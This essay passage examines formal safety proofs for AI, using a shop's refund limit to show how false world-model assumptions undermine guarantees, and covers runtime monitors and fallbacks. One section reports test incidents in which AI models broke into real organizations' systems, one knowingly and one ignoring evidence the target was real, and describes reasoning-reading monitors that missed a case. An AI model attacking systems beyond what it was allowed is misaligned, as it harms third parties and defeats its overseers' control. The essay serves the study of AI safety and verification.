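| 12:20 | 20 | 50 | 40 | allow |
| 12:56 | 20 | 20 | 40 | refuse |

The shop pays too much at 12:20, although the gate works exactly as its designers proved it would. With *reported* for the limit the service returns and *current* for the limit in force, the safety argument is:

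1. Theorem about the gate: G(refund → amount ≤ reported).
2. Assumption about the service: G(reported = current).
3. Conclusion: G(refund → amount ≤ current).

Line 1 is true all day, but line 2 is false from noon until 12:55, so line 3 doesn't follow during that time. A later audit of the gate's log would find no violation either, because the log contains the reported limit.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) argue in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that a guarantee proved about a model applies to the deployed system if the assumptions linking the two are true. They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on software that controls physical machinery. Researchers rarely stated their assumptions precisely enough to test. Their assumptions about sensors were often vague, and they seldom stated any about neural networks.

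The shop could use a weaker assumption, that the reported limit was in force at some time in the past hour, which is true even at 12:20. Together with line 1, this assumption proves that every refund is within a limit that was in force at some time during the past hour. With this weaker guarantee, the shop can still keep refunds within the current limit if it suspends them for an hour whenever it lowers the limit.

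Dropping the assumption altogether would go too far. The modelled service could then return any number, and a model checker would find a run in which it returns 5,000 and line 3 fails. Seshia and colleagues describe the same difficulty with self-driving cars. A model that allows every possible traffic behaviour produces too many spurious bug reports, but it may be impossible to list all the variables a more realistic model would need.

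### Proposals for proofs about the world

Some researchers want safety proofs that cover far more than a refund limit. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that engineers can model physical, digital and social systems precisely, and that powerful hardware should run only programs that carry a proof of safety. Without such a proof, drones would not fly and DNA synthesis machines would not operate. An untrusted AI system could write both the program and the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. One proof checker the paper mentions has only 300 lines of Python. People would still control the specification, with help from AI.

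They call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is correct for a completely described finite computer, because a program could in principle check every state. If the description is incomplete, the proof may be missing only because the description leaves something out. For example, if nobody has documented when the policy service updates its copy, nobody can prove line 3, even if the service updates it instantly.

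Tegmark and Omohundro also write that no AI can do what is provably impossible. This claim needs a similar condition, because the payment at 12:20 is provably impossible in a model where the reported limit always equals the current one.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes the proof's dependence on a world model explicit. Its approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The verifier can establish a bound on the probability of harm instead of proving that harm never happens.

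The world model can also include a probability that it is wrong. Suppose this probability is at most ε at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If a system is provably safe for n steps in the model, it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls as runs get longer, as does the chance of a session without a violation, but the harder problem is justifying a value for ε. At the refund desk, past data might support a tiny value until noon, when somebody changes a setting and the model becomes wrong for 55 minutes.

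### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Critics argued in 2024 that such models were not feasible for the most serious threats. To predict from physics alone whether a new virus would harm people, one would have to simulate a human body. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple bacterium. A simulation also needs data about its starting state, and in 2024 a detailed map of about one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

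Another objection is that a proof about a design may not apply to the deployed machine. The buyer of a DNA synthesis machine can check a proof about its design, but can't easily check that the machine in the laboratory matches that design. A chatbot's user can't inspect the machine it runs on at all.

These objections are strongest against the broadest proposals. Tegmark and Omohundro want biochemical design systems to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a narrower goal, a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking each order against a list of those pathogens' sequences doesn't require a model of the human body, but it doesn't protect against harmful sequences missing from the list. In another example, they call for a bound on the risk from any given sequence, and the objections apply in full to that proposal.

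Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would itself need an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. This shows at most that one can exist inside an AI system, but people also have to be able to read and check it. A safety proof also has to cover every plan that could cause harm, whereas an attacker needs to predict only that one plan will work.

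Their better reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, and people can only write down the ones they have thought of.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, describes the problem as a series of gaps. The table applies the talk's four levels to the refund desk.

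| Level | At the refund desk | What can go wrong before the next level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Property | Customers get only money that the shop owes them. | The formula omits a condition, such as who owns a gift card. |
| Specification | G(refund → amount ≤ reported) | The gate's code contains a bug. |
| Implementation | The gate's code | The service returns an old limit, or the hardware fails. |
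| Reality | Money leaves the shop's account. | – |

A proof about the code, as in LEANGUARD, can close the gap between the specification and the implementation. The gap between the proof's model of the world and the world itself is harder to close, and it includes the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips they run on.

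Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that it matches reality. The talk recommends spending the time directly on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. Hatfield-Dodds still considers formal methods a valuable part of a mix of approaches.

Moving the problem can still help if the new question is easier. A programmer can work out how old the reported limit can be by reading the policy service's code. Reading code can't settle whether a message could mislead anyone who reads it, and a world model for that question would have to include the readers.

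### Designing systems so that proofs are possible

Defenders of these proposals reply that engineers can design a system so that its safety can be proved, instead of trying to verify whatever system they already have. The shop could store the limit in the payment service and have the service lock the limit while making a payment. Line 2 would then be a theorem about the payment service's code instead of an assumption about someone else's code.

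There is good evidence that this works for protecting software. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified components, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter.

Proving that a program never harms anything else is harder. To show that an agent's ordinary-looking requests can't trigger an unknown fault in another company's server, a verifier would need a model of that server that includes the fault. The shop can redesign its own payment service, but it can't change the bank's computers or its customers.

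Tegmark and Omohundro would also redesign the AI. They expect neural networks to discover useful algorithms, which other programs would then turn into ordinary code with proofs. In their view, neural networks are powerful because of how they learn, so the replacement code could run just as well. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning is best at. Both views can be right about different parts of the refund desk. Checking an amount against a limit takes one line of code, but nobody has written a verified program that reads a customer's complaint as well as a language model does.

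### What cheap proofs change

In 2023, the labor required was a serious objection to formal verification. According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), the 2009 version of the seL4 microkernel had 8,700 lines of code, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is half a working day and 23 lines of proof per line of code.

AI has weakened this objection considerably. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both come with versions Lean can check. Such systems should be able to write many of the long but less original proofs that software needs. De Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*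 (2026) that verification stops being a burden when AI can produce verified software as easily as unverified software. De Moura also expects months of testing for some products to shrink to hours.

But VP ≠ VNP was an unusually convenient target. Mathematicians had agreed on its exact statement decades earlier, and the statement is about numbers and polynomials, so changes in the world can't make it out of date. A shop that wants a proof about refunds first has to decide what to prove and find out how its policy service behaves. Lean cannot reject the false line 2, because the conclusion does follow from lines 1 and 2.

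AI can help with these earlier steps too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose specifications and to find cases in which two proposed specifications differ. An agent with access to the policy service's code could discover the hourly copy. When proofs take little work, it also becomes practical to include more of the system in the theorem, or to replace a false assumption with a weaker one and prove everything again the same day. But somebody still has to compare the model with the world, and for people and living cells that requires observation and experiments.

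The British research agency ARIA has changed its plans for similar reasons. Its £59 million programme on such guarantees, *Safeguarded AI*, began under Dalrymple's direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency decided not to fund a dedicated team to train AI for this work because general models would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved £18 million from that plan to tools for modelling and proof.

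In a May 2026 account of the programme, Ammann also drops part of the original goal, which was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". Timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading candidate in 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations. A firewall is a sensible place to start because much of its environment consists of data in known formats. Ammann expects that as proofs scale up, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people will need to examine those most carefully.

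### A test environment with a false assumption

A series of incidents at Anthropic shows how a simple assumption can fail, though no formal proof was involved. The company was running cybersecurity tests in which a model had to find secret information on a practice machine. The prompts described the test environment as a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's first account, from July 2026, a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests had left the environment connected to the internet. Models then gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

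Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had reached another company's systems during testing. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs in which it thought internet access had been possible, and found three incidents. This first list of places where the assumption might be false was incomplete. It left out a set of runs that also had access, and a fourth incident turned up among those in August.

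Suppose someone had proved that a model in this test could affect only the practice machines. If the proof had assumed the network its designers intended, with no outside connection, the theorem could have been correct and the incidents would still have happened. A proof about the network's actual settings might have exposed the mistake, if it covered the setting that was wrong.

The false assumption doesn't fully explain what the models did. In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, but it revised this view in September. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. Another, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed parts of that run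 with clearer signs of reality, its behaviour didn't change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. Correcting the prompt might therefore not have been enough. Anthropic believes isolating the tests from the internet, as intended, would have prevented the incidents.

### Checking assumptions during a run

Since assumptions can become false after a proof is finished, a program can monitor them while the system runs. Seshia and colleagues recommend choosing assumptions with this in mind, even if that means assuming slightly more than the proof strictly needs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, lists what engineers should specify for each monitored condition. For the refund limit, the list could look like this:

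| What to specify | Refund desk |
| --- | --- |
| The assumption | The reported limit is at most five minutes old. |
| The signal, and how often to check it | The time when the service last read the limit, before every refund |
| The rule for deciding that the assumption has failed | The time is more than five minutes ago, or missing. |
| The response and its deadline | Hold the refund before any money moves. |
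| Who resolves the problem | The manager on duty |

This check would have stopped the refund at 12:20, when the copy was 25 minutes old. With hourly updates, it would also hold refunds for about 55 minutes of every hour, so the shop would have to update the copy more often. The check would still allow an overpayment if the limit changed two minutes after an update.

The monitor also relies on assumptions. If the service stamps each answer with the time it was sent instead of the time the service read the limit, every answer looks fresh. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) argues that a monitor should distinguish between established, violated and unknown conditions, and treat conditions as unknown when their evidence is outdated. Periodic checks also don't show that a condition will hold for the next action.

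The evidence should come from a source other than the agent. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the records of its incidents, those that read the models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A separate program that tries to reach an outside address before each test would avoid this weakness, but it could still miss a connection that allows only certain addresses or one that opens after the check.

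A monitor can also check for unexpected behavior that nobody listed. Ammann proposes checking whether incoming observations fit the mathematical model of the environment. This check could reveal a policy service that suddenly returns 5,000, but it would probably miss the outdated limit of 50, because 50 had been a normal answer all morning.

### Fallbacks and narrow limits

Once a monitor finds that an assumption has failed, the system needs something safe to do. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes three options: allow fewer actions, switch to more cautious rules, or pass decisions to people. Shutting the system down isn't always safe. A self-driving car, in Dalrymple and colleagues' example, needs a backup controller that can bring it to a safe state if the main one has to be switched off.

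A fallback can fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared failure in sensors, models or timing can invalidate both the decision to allow an action and the fallback. Suppose the shop's fallback is to pay only half the reported limit. At 12:20 that would be 25 dollars, which is still too much. Gopinath requires that a fallback not depend on the premise that failed. Sending every refund to a manager meets this requirement if the manager looks up the limit somewhere else.

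A fallback that holds refunds when the policy service's answers look old makes customers wait for money the shop owes them, and an attacker who can make those answers look old can stop all refunds. The fallback also does nothing about payments that went out before the monitor noticed a problem.

The shop can reduce its dependence on assumptions by giving the agents a narrower job. They could handle only card refunds of up to 20 dollars on domestic orders, with the limit fixed in the gate's code. The gate then doesn't need a policy service to check the amount, but a manager who lowers the limit has to remember to change the code. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how long a system runs as well. After a fixed period, it would shut down or enter a safe mode unless it passed verification again. Shorter periods make the proof easier and leave less time for the world to change, but the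 system can still cause harm within the period if its model of the world is wrong.

Something also has to detect when a case falls outside the narrow job. If the order database lists a foreign order as domestic, the gate will apply the wrong rules to it. In Anthropic's tests, the intended domain was already narrow, but the boundary meant to keep the models inside it failed. The shop's staff still have to handle the larger and foreign refunds, and if there are too many, the shop will be tempted to widen the agents' job before anyone has checked whether the old assumptions still hold.
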